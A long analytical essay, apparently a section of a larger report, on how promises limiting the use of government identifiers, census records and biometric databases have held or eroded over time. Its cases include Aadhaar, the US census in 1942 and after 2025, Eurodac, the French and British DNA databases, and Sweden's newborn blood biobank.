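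The promise had lasted nearly fourteen years from when the first numbers were issued, or a little over seventeen from the 2003 law. The Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, had warned in its census judgment of 15 December 1983 that a uniform identifier across all registers would be a decisive step towards cataloguing the whole person. The federal data protection commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, opposed the 2021 law for this reason and preferred Austria's system, which gives a person a different code in each area of government. The government judged that system too complicated and relied instead on safeguards such as controlled exchanges between different areas of government and an online page where people can see which offices have shared their data.

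### India's Aadhaar

India's original promise was more about whether the number would be compulsory than about what it would be used for. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, issued its first twelve-digit number in September 2010. It takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises from most people who enrol, and compares these with its existing records so that nobody gets two numbers. A ration shop, for example, can then send a customer's number and fingerprint to the central database to check whether they match.

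In its strategy paper of April 2010, the Authority said that it would not make enrolment mandatory but that governments and other bodies were free to do so. "Voluntary" was thus a promise only about the Authority's own conduct, and a person who needed subsidised cooking gas could still be required to enrol to get it. Public bodies soon began requiring the number. In practice the promise had failed by September 2013, less than three and a half years after the paper, when the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for not having a number.

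A 2016 Act then made much of the compulsion lawful by letting governments require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits, mainly to stop payments to duplicate or invented recipients. The Act also let companies use Aadhaar. In 2017 Parliament required most taxpayers to give their Aadhaar number on their tax returns.

On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four judges to one. The majority accepted its compulsory use for welfare and income tax, but struck down the provision that companies had relied on to use it, as well as the rules forcing people to link Aadhaar to bank accounts and mobile phones. The government partly reversed the limit on companies with an emergency ordinance in March 2019, and an Act in July confirmed that banks and telephone companies could check customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed. In January 2025 new rules let other private companies apply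 to use it for services that the government considers in the public interest. The ministry's examples included travel, hospitality and online shopping. Companies can use Aadhaar again, though the need for consent and official approval makes this use narrower than the use the judges struck down.

The promise about fingerprints and irises has held up better. When a court in Goa ordered the Authority to give biometric data to investigators in a criminal case, the Authority appealed, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court barred it from handing over anyone's biometrics without written consent. The 2016 Act forbade sharing core biometrics "for any reason whatsoever", but a separate section relaxed the limits on using them for national security. The Court struck down that section in 2018 because it gave the power to officials who were too junior and didn't involve a judge. In 2019, Parliament amended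 the Act to give the power to a more senior official, but still didn't require a judge to be involved.

### Hungary's ban on a universal number

In Hungary, by contrast, the communist government had given everyone a personal number for use throughout the state. On 13 April 1991, the new Constitutional Court ruled in decision 15/1991 that an identifier for unrestricted use was unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that people cannot control what the state knows about them if any office can combine its files with any other's, and that collecting data for no definite purpose was unlawful in itself.

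Parliament allowed the old number to stay in use for a transitional period, and in 1995 the Court struck down parts of an austerity package that would have prolonged its wider use. A 1996 law replaced the old number with separate ones for tax, social insurance and the population register, and restricted who could use each.

The ruling has since lost its formal force. The governing party, Fidesz, had the two-thirds majority needed to replace the constitution, and in 2013 its Fourth Amendment repealed all the Constitutional Court's decisions from before 2012, while preserving the legal effects they had already had. Hungarians still used separate numbers into the 2020s, but by then the state had built a register for its online services that can link a person's identifiers through encrypted codes. Offices can use it to get some of the benefits of a universal number.

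### Statutes, courts and constitutions

Laws limiting the use of these numbers restrained people outside the government more than the government itself. Australian law kept banks and landlords from using the tax file number as a general customer number, but it restrained the government only until ministers asked Parliament to allow another use. Germany's rule lasted far longer, though it was no harder to amend. This is probably because Australia could already see a way to save money by using the number in welfare agencies when it made its promise, whereas German officials did not seriously pursue a shared identifier across agencies until they were trying to put public services online.

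Courts acted faster, and sometimes achieved a good deal without striking anything down. Goddard's remarks changed police practice within days, although Willcock had lost. India's judges placed a much larger formal limit on private use, but the government began to reverse it after five months. In both countries the court could say what existing law allowed, but ministers could still ask Parliament to change the law.

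Hungary's Constitutional Court had more power because Parliament could not overrule it by ordinary statute. Its ruling stood for 22 years and forced the state to rebuild its records around separate numbers. Those numbers stayed in use after the ruling lost its formal authority, probably because merging them again would have been expensive. In Britain, cost had earlier helped to end a register that the courts had upheld.

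## Did census confidentiality hold in the United States?

Identity numbers often spread to new uses because nobody had clearly ruled those uses out. For the US census, President Taft's 1910 proclamation explicitly ruled out taxation, army service and law enforcement. Congress later made the promise law, suspended it for five years, then restored and tightened it. Other parts of the government kept asking for census returns throughout.

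### From a proclamation to a statute

Census officials first developed their confidentiality rules to reassure businesses. In the early 1900s the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies, wanted to read manufacturers' census forms. The head of the department that contained both bureaus ordered the Census Bureau to give it access. The census director refused, because his staff had collected the forms under a pledge of secrecy. According to Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, the dispute reached the cabinet, which sided with the director.

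In 1909 Congress passed a law for the 1910 census that protected information about businesses. The Bureau could use it "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", and only sworn census staff could see the individual forms. The law gave ordinary people no such protection. They had only a promise in a proclamation by President Taft. During the First World War, officials argued that a proclamation did not have the force of law, and they used names and ages from the 1910 returns to investigate and prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft.

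Taft's promise to individuals had lasted about seven years, ending with a use he had specifically ruled out. Smaller exceptions followed. In 1922 the census director, William Steuart, admitted that the Bureau was "regularly furnishing" the tax service with children's ages to help it enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour. The aim is hard to object to, but the practice involved both taxation and law enforcement, and Steuart himself was unhappy about it. Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the separate Bureau of Labor Statistics, was more stubborn. When a congressional committee chairman threatened to subpoena individual car manufacturers' returns, Stewart reportedly answered, "You do, and I'll burn them first."

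In 1929, with the Census Bureau's support, Congress gave individuals the same protection as businesses. It also banned any use of census information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". Anderson and Seltzer quote this clause in *Discussion*, their reply to another scholar's article on census ethics.

The first test came within a year, when the Women's Bureau, a federal agency that studied women's working conditions, asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York. The women had little to fear from the request, but the Census Bureau refused it, and in 1930 the Attorney General confirmed that it was entitled to. The refusal was a useful precedent because a Bureau that had turned away an agency wanting to help the people on the list could more easily turn away one that wanted to arrest them. In 1936 the Bureau also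 declined to register workers for Social Security, which would have required census staff to compile files on named people for another agency.

### How the wartime repeal happened

In the autumn of 1939, with war under way in Europe, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) proposed giving itself and military intelligence access to individual census returns. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, said the Census Bureau had flatly refused a number of requests about people under investigation, including a Japanese American. Those refusals were in keeping with the 1929 law. The Justice Department's draft bill allowed the Attorney General or the head of either armed service to have the records whenever he thought it would serve "the public welfare".

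The census director, William Lane Austin, organised the opposition. The 1940 census was months away, and his side argued that people would be less willing to answer if the FBI could read their forms. It was also an election year. Early in 1940, President Roosevelt took the advice of his budget director, Harold Smith, and agreed not to send the bill to Congress.

Both of these reasons for keeping the promise were gone by the end of 1940, when the public had answered the census and Roosevelt had won his third term. This closely fits Kydland and Prescott's account of why sincere promises fail, since the government needed people's trust much more before the count than after it.

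Early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, was a political functionary who had handled patronage appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of his confirmation, Capt was working to revive the plan. His bill was milder than the FBI's, but it would have let officials use any individual's return "in connection with the national defense program", under rules written by the Secretary of Commerce and approved by the President. The Senate passed it in August 1941. The House Census Committee was suspicious of the bill and did not act on it all autumn.

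Capt got his way only after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and even then it took him several attempts:

- On 11 December he proposed that Roosevelt get round the law with an executive order. Nothing came of it.
- The administration was drafting a large bill of emergency powers, the Second War Powers bill. The budget director refused to include the repeal.
- On 4 February 1942 the Secretary of Commerce, at Capt's instigation, sent the repeal to the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment. The committee quickly approved it.

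The *New York Times* reported that the committee had taken back the 1940 promise of confidentiality, and that officials wanted the data to find Japanese Americans who had evaded evacuation from the coast. The bill became law on 27 March 1942. Section 1402 contained the repeal and let the head of any federal agency request census records by telling the Secretary of Commerce in writing that they were for use in the war.

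The 1929 protection had lasted nearly thirteen years, and the assurance given to people who filled in the 1940 census had lasted about two years. Anderson and Seltzer emphasise that the campaign for repeal came from the administration, and above all from the head of the agency that had made the promise. The agency's previous director had been determined to stop the repeal and blocked it in 1940. His successor supported it but could not get it through the House in 1941, though he had a text ready when the war came.

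In the 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules for requests on 9 May 1942, three agencies used the new power to make at least 31 requests for business data. Anderson and Seltzer calculate that the same rate over five years would have produced about 600. There is no comparable count of requests for data about individuals. Many of the business requests that Anderson and Seltzer traced look harmless. The Treasury, for example, wanted lists of department stores and clothing shops so that it could send them posters advertising war bonds.

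### Neighbourhoods and names

The Census Bureau gave the government tables showing how many people of "Japanese race" lived in each small area, down to the city block. It also gave the government a list of Japanese Americans' names and addresses.

The tables came first and probably did far more harm. The Army was preparing to remove the whole Japanese American population of the West Coast, more than 100,000 people, to inland camps. The tables contained no names, but soldiers could use them to decide which streets to search. Kenneth Prewitt, the former census director, told LAist, a Los Angeles news site, that the Bureau could tell the Army which blocks were much more likely to have Japanese American residents. Capt sent his chief statistician for research, Calvert Dedrick, to help the Army. On 21 March 1942, six days before the repeal became law, Capt sent him a telegram telling him not to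 be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

Prewitt's view is that the law prohibited revealing anyone's identity, and the tables did not do that. A good argument against this view is that the 1929 Act also banned using census information to people's detriment, and driving people out of their homes plainly harmed them. The Bureau's conduct before the repeal was lawful only if that clause covered individual forms and not the totals drawn from them. Most people who answered the census in 1940 would surely not have made that distinction.

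Statisticians usually divide data into individual records, which they protect, and totals, which they publish. Anderson and Seltzer propose a third category, "meso data", for tables covering areas so small that officials can use them to find members of a vulnerable group. They argue that a statistical agency should check such tables for possible misuse before releasing them. Since a city may need the same block counts to decide where to build a school, the agency has to judge who is asking and why, which is awkward for an organisation that prefers to treat all users alike.

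The known list of names came later, in August 1943. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau requested it for the Secret Service, which protects the President, and the Bureau supplied it in seven days. Published accounts disagree about how many names it contained. The request covered only the Washington area, far from the coast that the Army had cleared.

The official reason for the request was a threat to Roosevelt. In March 1942, a Japanese American man on a train to the Manzanar camp in California had told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill the President. By the time of the request, seventeen months later, he had been hospitalized with schizophrenia, and Seltzer told Scientific American that he was no imminent threat. It is also unclear why an incident in California called for a list of people in Washington, D.C.

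Seltzer thought the reply, which took seven days, pointed to "a well-established path", meaning that the Bureau had probably handed over names before. This is a reasonable suspicion, though a cabinet member's wartime request might have been answered that quickly anyway. He and Anderson found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI. None of the five concerned Japanese Americans.

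### Why it stayed unknown until 2007

Section 1402 was temporary and Congress had to keep renewing it, whereas Britain's wartime register had no renewal deadline. Congress let the section lapse at the end of March 1947, along with many other wartime powers, and the 1929 law applied again.

Roosevelt's rules for section 1402 should have left a clear record of who had asked for what, but agencies had to send the budget office copies of their requests only when they wanted information "of a statistical character". Requests for the names of people to watch, the most dangerous kind, were not statistical and so escaped this check. Once the practice became routine, agencies often approached census officials without going through the Commerce Department. Because so little was on file, later census officials may well have believed their own denials that the Bureau had ever released names. In 2000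 Prewitt, then the director, apologised publicly for the neighbourhood tables. He said afterwards that the available evidence and "Bureau lore" had indicated that no names were released. When Anderson and Seltzer presented the memos in March 2007, he called the evidence convincing. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the two researchers called on the Bureau to disavow its denials.

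### Title 13 and the courts

After 1947 the pressure came mainly from agencies that wanted information about companies. The Munitions Board, which planned military supplies, asked for manufacturers' returns later that year. After a long exchange between departments, the government agreed that the Census Bureau would release a return only if the company consented. In 1948 the tax service wanted the returns of a canning company. The Secretary of Commerce, two months into the job, wondered whether it was "good government practice" to keep information from the head of another department. His census staff, who knew why the rule existed, drafted a letter that again proposed asking for consent, and after some hesitation he signed it.

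The case for sharing business returns was stronger than these refusals suggest. In 1953 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, complained that it already had the power to demand the same information from companies. The Bureau's secrecy therefore made companies fill in two forms without protecting them from the Commission. A review committee accepted that this was wasteful but still concluded that the Bureau "cannot grant that wish", reasoning that companies gave the Bureau intimate records because it had a reputation for keeping them to itself.

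Title 13, the census code of 1954, keeps the main parts of the 1929 promise. Section 9 forbids census officials to use people's information for anything except statistics, to publish it in a way that identifies anyone, or to let anyone but sworn staff examine individual returns. However, *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022) shows that for most of the country's history the law set out how officials could release individual answers, while banning published tables that identified anyone. Congress removed most of this permission only in 1976. The rule in the Bureau's current statement, that people's answers "can only be used to produce statistics", is therefore about fifty years old.

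The most serious legal challenge concerned the copies that companies often kept of the census forms they sent to the Bureau. In the late 1950s, antitrust investigators who could not get the originals ordered the St. Regis Paper Company to produce its copies. The company refused, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the law restricted only what officials did with the returns they had received, so it did not cover copies held by the company.

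This was a defensible reading of the statute, but it had an absurd result. A company that had told the Bureau the truth under a promise of confidentiality could be made to give the same answers to the agency it feared most, because it had kept copies. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the government was haggling over the scope of its own promise. In 1962, within a year of the statisticians' loss in court, Congress amended Title 13 to protect the copies too. It no doubt helped that those exposed were businesses, which had many more lawyers and friends in Washington than Japanese Americans had in 1942.

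In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress had protected the raw census data, not merely people's identities, and that the Bureau had no discretion to release its address lists. Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver had sought the lists because they believed the 1980 census had missed some of their residents, partly by recording occupied homes as vacant. They stood to lose federal money and political representation from an undercount, and they argued that an address list did not reveal what anyone had said about themselves. The Bureau had also succeeded in keeping its forms from the FBI in Colorado Springs two years earlier, and together the two outcomes made Title 13 look very strong.

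### After 11 September 2001

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 were the closest equivalent to Pearl Harbor since the law was restored. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks. Section 508 let terrorism investigators with a court order obtain records from the government's education statistics agency. Another provision let investigators demand business records and other "tangible things". Congress did not mention the census, so it was unclear whether investigators could use this general power to demand census records.

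In January 2010, with a new census about to begin, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that the Patriot Act did not override the confidentiality of census returns. This settled the question for the time being, but such an opinion is closer to a published policy than to a statute, because a later administration can ask the same office to reconsider.

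In 2002 and 2003 the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security tables showing where people of Arab ancestry lived, some of them broken down by postal code. The handover became public in 2004. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer called "patently absurd". Christa Jones, a Bureau official, defended the release to Scientific American, saying the information was already public.

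Jones's defence is legally sound. Anyone with patience could have assembled the same tables, and nobody has shown that the department used them against anyone. But a statistical agency saves investigators time when it sorts public data by ancestry, and Prewitt had apologised for much the same kind of help only a few years earlier. Hussam Ayloush of the Council on American-Islamic Relations told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that many Muslim and Arab Americans suspected federal officials of violating their privacy rights. By 2018, 28 per cent of people surveyed were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would not keep their 2020 answers confidential, according to OPB (2025), a public broadcaster in Oregon.

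### What the Trump administration has tried since 2025

The second Trump administration has changed who runs the Bureau, how it hides individuals in its figures and what it studies, without asking Congress to repeal Title 13.

The director, Robert Santos, resigned in February 2025. His deputy, Ron Jarmin, ran the Bureau until September, when George Cook, a political appointee at the Commerce Department, became acting director, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). The administration also disbanded the committee of outside advisers for the 2030 census. A year later the Commerce Department cut a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded an explanation (Wang 2026, *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference*). Census returns are still as confidential in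 law as they were, but these changes remove some of the people and rules that would hinder an improper request, as Austin did in 1939.

Under the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against statistical noise, the Census Bureau can hide individuals only by publishing less detailed figures or leaving some out, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Bureau must still protect people's identities, and it can do so if it withholds enough. The Bureau's leaders have said that the order does not cover working papers and conference research, according to The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026).

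Noise matters because it blurs small-area tables like those the Army used in 1942. If a block's published count might be off by several people, it is a poor guide to which houses to search. America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued to challenge the noise in the 2020 census and force the Bureau to release new figures. Judges ruled that it had sued too late, and it refiled the case in February 2026, according to 404 Media. The Bureau's critics include many researchers who simply want more accurate data, so opposing noise is not in itself a sign of bad intentions.

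The most direct challenge to the promise came on 18 August 2026. The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026) compared a commercial file of people who had voted with government records of citizenship. Of nearly 160 million voters, it classified over 128 million as citizens and over 24,000 as noncitizens, who may not vote in federal elections. It had not yet analysed another 32 million. Trump said the result proved he had won in 2020.

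The study did not prove this. Even if all 24,000 were noncitizens, they cast about 0.015 per cent of the votes, spread across the whole country. Most of them may also be errors, since wrongly labelling one citizen in every 5,300 as a noncitizen would produce the entire total. House Oversight Democrats (2026) complained that the Bureau had not defined a "high-confidence" match, discussed possible errors or said who wrote the study. They also said the Bureau had brought in at least six people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, to work on a wider project that included the study.

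The study's flaws do not necessarily mean that the Bureau broke its promise. The Bureau published rounded totals for each state and said that its team had not seen any names. It justified the work under an old provision that lets it compile statistics on crime. The Democrats replied that this provision covers only information collected through the ten-yearly census, and does not let the Bureau merge outside files and draw conclusions from them. Stephen Richer, a former Arizona election official, made a broader objection in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He pointed out that the Bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes.

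By the letter of section 9, a count of suspected offenders is still a statistic, so the study does not mark the end of the promise. But it brings the Bureau much closer to a use that Taft had ruled out. To produce the totals, the Bureau had to link individual voters to their citizenship records. Anyone who could turn the links back into names would have a list of people to prosecute or deport. Only the law and the staff who apply it prevent this. The law allows access only to sworn staff, but these can include outsiders whom the Bureau hires for a few months and swears in.

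Jarmin once called the Bureau a "data roach motel", after a trap that cockroaches enter but never leave. According to Truthout, identifiable data come in from other agencies and do not go out in identifiable form. This protects the data, and Bureau policy extends the protection to records that originated elsewhere. But it also means the Bureau accumulates an enormous collection of linked records, which would be very valuable to investigators if the rule changed.

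The census may soon collect immigration status. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed rules for the 2030 count that would leave people without legal status, and other noncitizens without a green card, out of the totals used to divide seats in Congress among the states. The Bureau also asked for comments on whether to add a question about legal status to the form. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights group, objected that this would make the census less accurate and urged the Bureau to withdraw the proposal.

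The same proposal would remove questions about race and ethnicity from the census form. Civil rights groups oppose this because they use the answers to detect discrimination. But removing the questions would also deprive a future government of the category that officials used to locate Japanese Americans. A question on legal status would give that government a new category, and the people with the most to fear would have to rely on the promise of confidentiality when deciding whether to answer.

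### A long run without an equal test

Nobody has documented a case since 1947 in which the Bureau gave another agency a named person's census answers to use against that person. On this evidence, the restored promise to individuals has lasted 79 years so far. The promise to businesses ended in 1961, when the St. Regis ruling let investigators use what companies had told the census. The stronger promise made in 1962 has lasted 64 years so far.

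This record is good evidence that the law can withstand ordinary pressure. The Bureau refused antitrust lawyers, tax officials, cities and the FBI, and some of them had good reasons for asking. Title 13 also gives employees a strong motive to refuse, because anyone who wrongfully discloses a return can go to prison for up to five years. An official who receives an improper order can point to the penalty and ask for the order in writing.

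Title 13's record under ordinary pressure is much weaker evidence that it would hold in a war. The 1929 law had also withstood ordinary pressure, including repeated requests from Hoover. It failed when a frightened Congress, urged by the Bureau's own director, changed it less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress can amend Title 13 just as easily. In 2001 it opened education statistics to investigators, showing that it was still willing to open statistical records in an emergency. It may have spared the census out of respect for the promise, or because investigators had better sources and did not ask, in which case 2001 did not test the promise.

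Researchers also may not have found every disclosure. The Washington list stayed hidden for 64 years. If a similar handover took place in 1970 and stayed hidden as long, it would come to light in 2034.

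## How far have biometric databases moved beyond their first purpose?

Census answers soon lose much of their value to investigators because people move house and change jobs. Biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify a person, stays useful for much longer. Police can match a fingerprint taken at twenty to its owner at sixty, and people can't replace their fingerprints as they would a stolen bank card. DNA can also identify relatives, so one person's sample may lead police to a father or brother who never gave one.

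Biometrics make databases easier to link. Australian welfare offices had to collect claimants' tax file numbers before they could match files with the Tax Office. The owners of two fingerprint databases need only compatible software, because a person's prints already serve as a shared identifier.

A biometric database also produces more matches as it grows, so police always have a reason to ask for more records. Suppose police hold 10,000 unidentified DNA traces from crime scenes. If their database covers 20% of the people who left them, they can expect about 2,000 matches. Raising the coverage to 30% would add about 1,000 more without any new evidence, and would also make each future trace more likely to match.

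That reason is weaker if the extra people rarely commit crimes, because adding them hardly raises the coverage. According to a research brief from Belspo, the Belgian science policy office, the effectiveness of a DNA database depends on both its size and the statistical rules for deciding which profiles to admit. For example, an incomplete profile can be informative if it contains rare markers.

### Eurodac and the police

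European governments set up Eurodac to determine which country must handle an asylum claim. Under the Dublin Convention, only one country examines each claim, so officials in Germany, for example, need to know whether an applicant has already applied in Italy. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (2000) required member states to fingerprint asylum seekers aged 14 or over, and people caught crossing the external border irregularly, and to send the prints to a central database. Officials could process the data in the database only for the Convention's purposes, and no member state could amend this promise alone.

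The exception came in June 2013. The European Union's 2013 regulation let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Its supporters argued that police sometimes had good reason to think a suspect was an asylum seeker but could not find the person's prints anywhere else. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected in 2012 that the case for access was unproven. The final text imposed several conditions:

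- Police had to search their national fingerprint records first, then those of other member states and the EU's visa database.
- They needed reasonable grounds to believe that Eurodac would substantially help in a specific case, which ruled out routine bulk searches.
- A separate authority had to check each request, though in an emergency it could do so afterwards.
- Police could not pass the data to countries outside the EU, apart from a few closely associated ones. Otherwise a refugee's home government might have learned where the refugee was.

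These safeguards were serious, but the promise had still ended after twelve and a half years. Police could now compare a print from a crime scene with those of millions of asylum seekers who had never been suspects, but they could not do the same with most citizens, whose prints were in no database. Stasavage's argument about who can block a change is especially relevant here because asylum seekers could not vote for the governments or the parliament that approved this one.

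The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) went much further. Its title lists several purposes, including identifying people who are staying illegally. It adds facial images, names and identity documents to the fingerprints, and lowers the minimum age from 14 to six. One argument for including younger children was that officials could trace those who go missing or are trafficked. According to the Council of the EU's *Eurodac database*, the system keeps asylum applicants' data for ten years and data on people who enter or stay irregularly for five. Under the 2013 rules, it kept data on irregular border crossers for only eighteen months. Officials can also flag someone who might be a security threat, and police can access the data more easily.

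Eurodac's new rules have applied since 12 June 2026. Three days later, *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), by the Polish data protection authority UODO, described the change as turning a system for allocating asylum claims into a broader tool of migration policy. The database held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*.

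eu-LISA, the agency that runs Eurodac, launched the new system together with three shared components, according to its *New Eurodac enters operation*. A search portal lets an official query several EU databases at once, a common repository holds identity details from them, and a matching service compares fingerprints and faces across them. Under the rules, an investigator who searches the repository learns only which system holds a match, and must then apply to see the file. Even so, the databases are now linked, and such links make it tempting to reuse biometrics.

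Eurodac malfunctioned during an update on launch day, and the Dutch immigration service told Reuters that the database had not been fully working even before that (*EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day*, 2026). Eurodac will expand again in June 2029, when member states must also start recording people who receive temporary protection, the status the EU gave to Ukrainians who fled the Russian invasion.

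### France's DNA file

Eurodac's founders put its purpose in writing, while France's national DNA file (FNAEG) was limited by a list of crimes. Parliament created the file in a law of 17 June 1998 on sexual offences and the protection of minors, and at first it covered only people convicted of such offences.

According to a member's question in the Assemblée nationale (2013), the lower house of parliament, six laws between 2001 and 2007 extended the file from sexual offences to almost all of the middle tier of French offences, which includes theft and minor violence. Police could also sample suspects, not just convicted people. If the 1998 list counts as a promise, it lasted less than three and a half years. But the law did not say that Parliament would never add to the list, so "sexual offences only" is better read as a description of the file's original scope.

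The file grew slowly at first. In about 2005, a member of parliament was still asking, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 55882*, when the government would reach its initial target of 400,000 profiles. By 2011 the file held 1.75 million, more than four times that target, and by August 2013 the French data protection authority counted about 2.5 million people in it.

The growth did help solve crimes. According to the 2013 question, the file had produced 111,002 matches since its creation and helped solve two murders in Picardy. But a match is useful only if somebody acts on it. A justice inspection published by the French Ministry of Justice (2026) examined a case in which DNA from an attempted rape on 11 May 1999 was added to the file only in 2004, because of delays as the system expanded. Police took a man's DNA in custody in July 2010, and the file matched it to the 1999 sample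 that November. The court at Meaux then left the match unused for more than twelve years, a delay that millions of extra profiles could not have prevented.

In 2008, a French court gave Jean-Michel Aycaguer a two-month suspended sentence for hitting gendarmes with an umbrella at a farmers' protest. He then refused to give a sample for France's DNA database, and a court fined him. In *Aycaguer v. France* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated his right to private life. The database could keep a convicted person's profile for forty years, whether the crime was terrorism or hitting someone with an umbrella, and the person had no way to ask for its deletion. France's Constitutional Council had told the government in 2010 to match the retention period to the seriousness of the offence, but the government had not done so.

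France then slowly changed the rules. A law of March 2019 let convicted people ask for early deletion, and a decree of October 2021 set retention periods based on the seriousness of the offence and whether the person was a minor, according to the Council of Europe's *France reinforces the guarantees around the FNAEG (National Computerised DNA Database)*. These changes affect how long a profile stays in the file but leave the long list of offences that can put someone there largely unchanged.

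### Britain's mass deletion

Britain removed people from its DNA database on a much larger scale. When the database opened in April 1995, the law in England and Wales required police to destroy the DNA of anyone who was not convicted. Within about three and a half years, the police had broken this promise to people they had wrongly suspected. In 1998 they kept a man's sample after he was acquitted of burglary, and it matched DNA from the rape of an elderly woman. The trial judge refused to admit the evidence, but in December 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that a judge could admit it.

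The case shows why such promises are so hard to keep. Obeying the rule would have meant destroying the evidence against a suspected rapist, and few politicians want to defend that. In 2001 Parliament abolished the duty to destroy, and a 2003 law let police take DNA from anyone they arrested for an offence serious enough to go on police records. In the year to March 2007, police added 722,475 profiles and deleted 115 under the procedure for exceptional cases.

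Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. Police had arrested one, known as S, for attempted robbery when he was eleven, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors had dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. In December 2008, in *S and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping their DNA and fingerprints violated their right to private life. The judges objected above all to a "blanket and indiscriminate" policy that took no account of the person's age or the seriousness of the alleged offence. They also noted that Scotland had much tighter rules.

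The Labour government responded by proposing to keep most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years. After it lost the 2010 election, two parties that had both promised stricter limits formed a coalition, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 broadly followed the Scottish model. Police must now delete the DNA profile of anyone accused of a minor offence but not convicted. If someone is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, police can usually keep the profile for three years. If they arrest someone for a serious offence but bring no charge, they need permission to keep the profile from an independent commissioner. The Act created this post, which is described in the first report of the Biometrics Commissioner (2014). Police must also destroy the physical sample, which contains all of a person's genetic information, within six months unless they need it as evidence, according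 to Knowledge Hub's *DNA and Fingerprint Provisions*.

Brokenshire (2013), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* that the government had deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles of innocent people and almost as many fingerprint records. According to Parallel Parliament's *DNA and Fingerprint Databases* (2013), about 480,000 of the profiles came from children, and laboratories destroyed 7,753,000 samples. At the same time, police added the DNA of 6,800 convicted murderers and sex offenders whom they had previously missed.

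The deletions also help test the claim that a larger database is more useful. The Home Office's *National DNA Database annual report* for 2013–14 said that removing innocent people's profiles had not reduced the number of matches. One year's figures can't rule out a small loss, particularly as police were adding new offenders' profiles. But they fit the view that most of the database's value came from a minority of the people in it.

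Britain reversed course while the EU went on expanding Eurodac because the court's ruling made some change unavoidable and an election replaced the ministers who had wanted to do the minimum. The innocent people in the British database were also voters or their children, unlike most people in Eurodac. But the reversal had limits. A smaller database of mostly convicted people was much easier to defend, and *Was this an ending*, a history of the deletions, argues that stricter erasure helped to secure the database's future, at least for a time.

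### Newborn babies' blood

Parents let a nurse prick their baby's heel because the test can save the child's life. Sweden screens more than 100,000 babies a year for about 24 serious diseases and finds that 90 to 100 of the babies have one, according to Biobank Sverige's *PKU-biobanken en nationell resurs för hälsa* (2021). The screening laboratory keeps the leftover dried blood in the PKU biobank, which holds samples from 1975 onwards. Doctors can use a stored sample years later, for instance to find out whether a child's illness was present at birth.

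The *Law on biobanks in health care etc* (2002) gave parents a promise about how these samples would be used. According to the Swedish government's *Vissa ändringar som gäller PKU-biobanken*, the Act allowed health care providers to collect and keep the samples for listed medical purposes, such as diagnosis, research and checking the quality of the screening, but the list did not include catching criminals.

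In September 2003 a man stabbed Anna Lindh, Sweden's foreign minister, in a Stockholm department store, and she died the next day. Police asked the biobank for a suspect's newborn sample and got it. They relied on their general powers to obtain evidence, which the Biobank Act did not expressly override, so lawyers could argue that nobody had broken the law. But parents would surely have understood a list of medical purposes to exclude a murder inquiry. If so, the promise lasted about sixteen months after the Act passed. The request was unnecessary, since police could have taken a sample from the suspect himself.

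The second exception was much easier to justify. The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 500 Swedes on holiday in South-East Asia, many of them children. Investigators normally identify disaster victims by dental records, but young children often have little dental work to compare. A committee of the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, therefore proposed a new section of the Biobank Act so that investigators could use the newborn samples. Parliament passed it within weeks and set it to expire in mid-2006. The change let families bury their children, and few parents would probably have objected.

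Both cases involved identifying someone from a medical sample, but Parliament debated the second use, limited it to one disaster and let it lapse. The murder case left more uncertainty, because police had shown that they could get a sample without asking Parliament. That matters for health as well as privacy, because distrust could lead parents to refuse the test. About one Swedish baby in a thousand has one of the diseases it detects, so if 1 per cent of parents refused, doctors would miss roughly one sick child a year.

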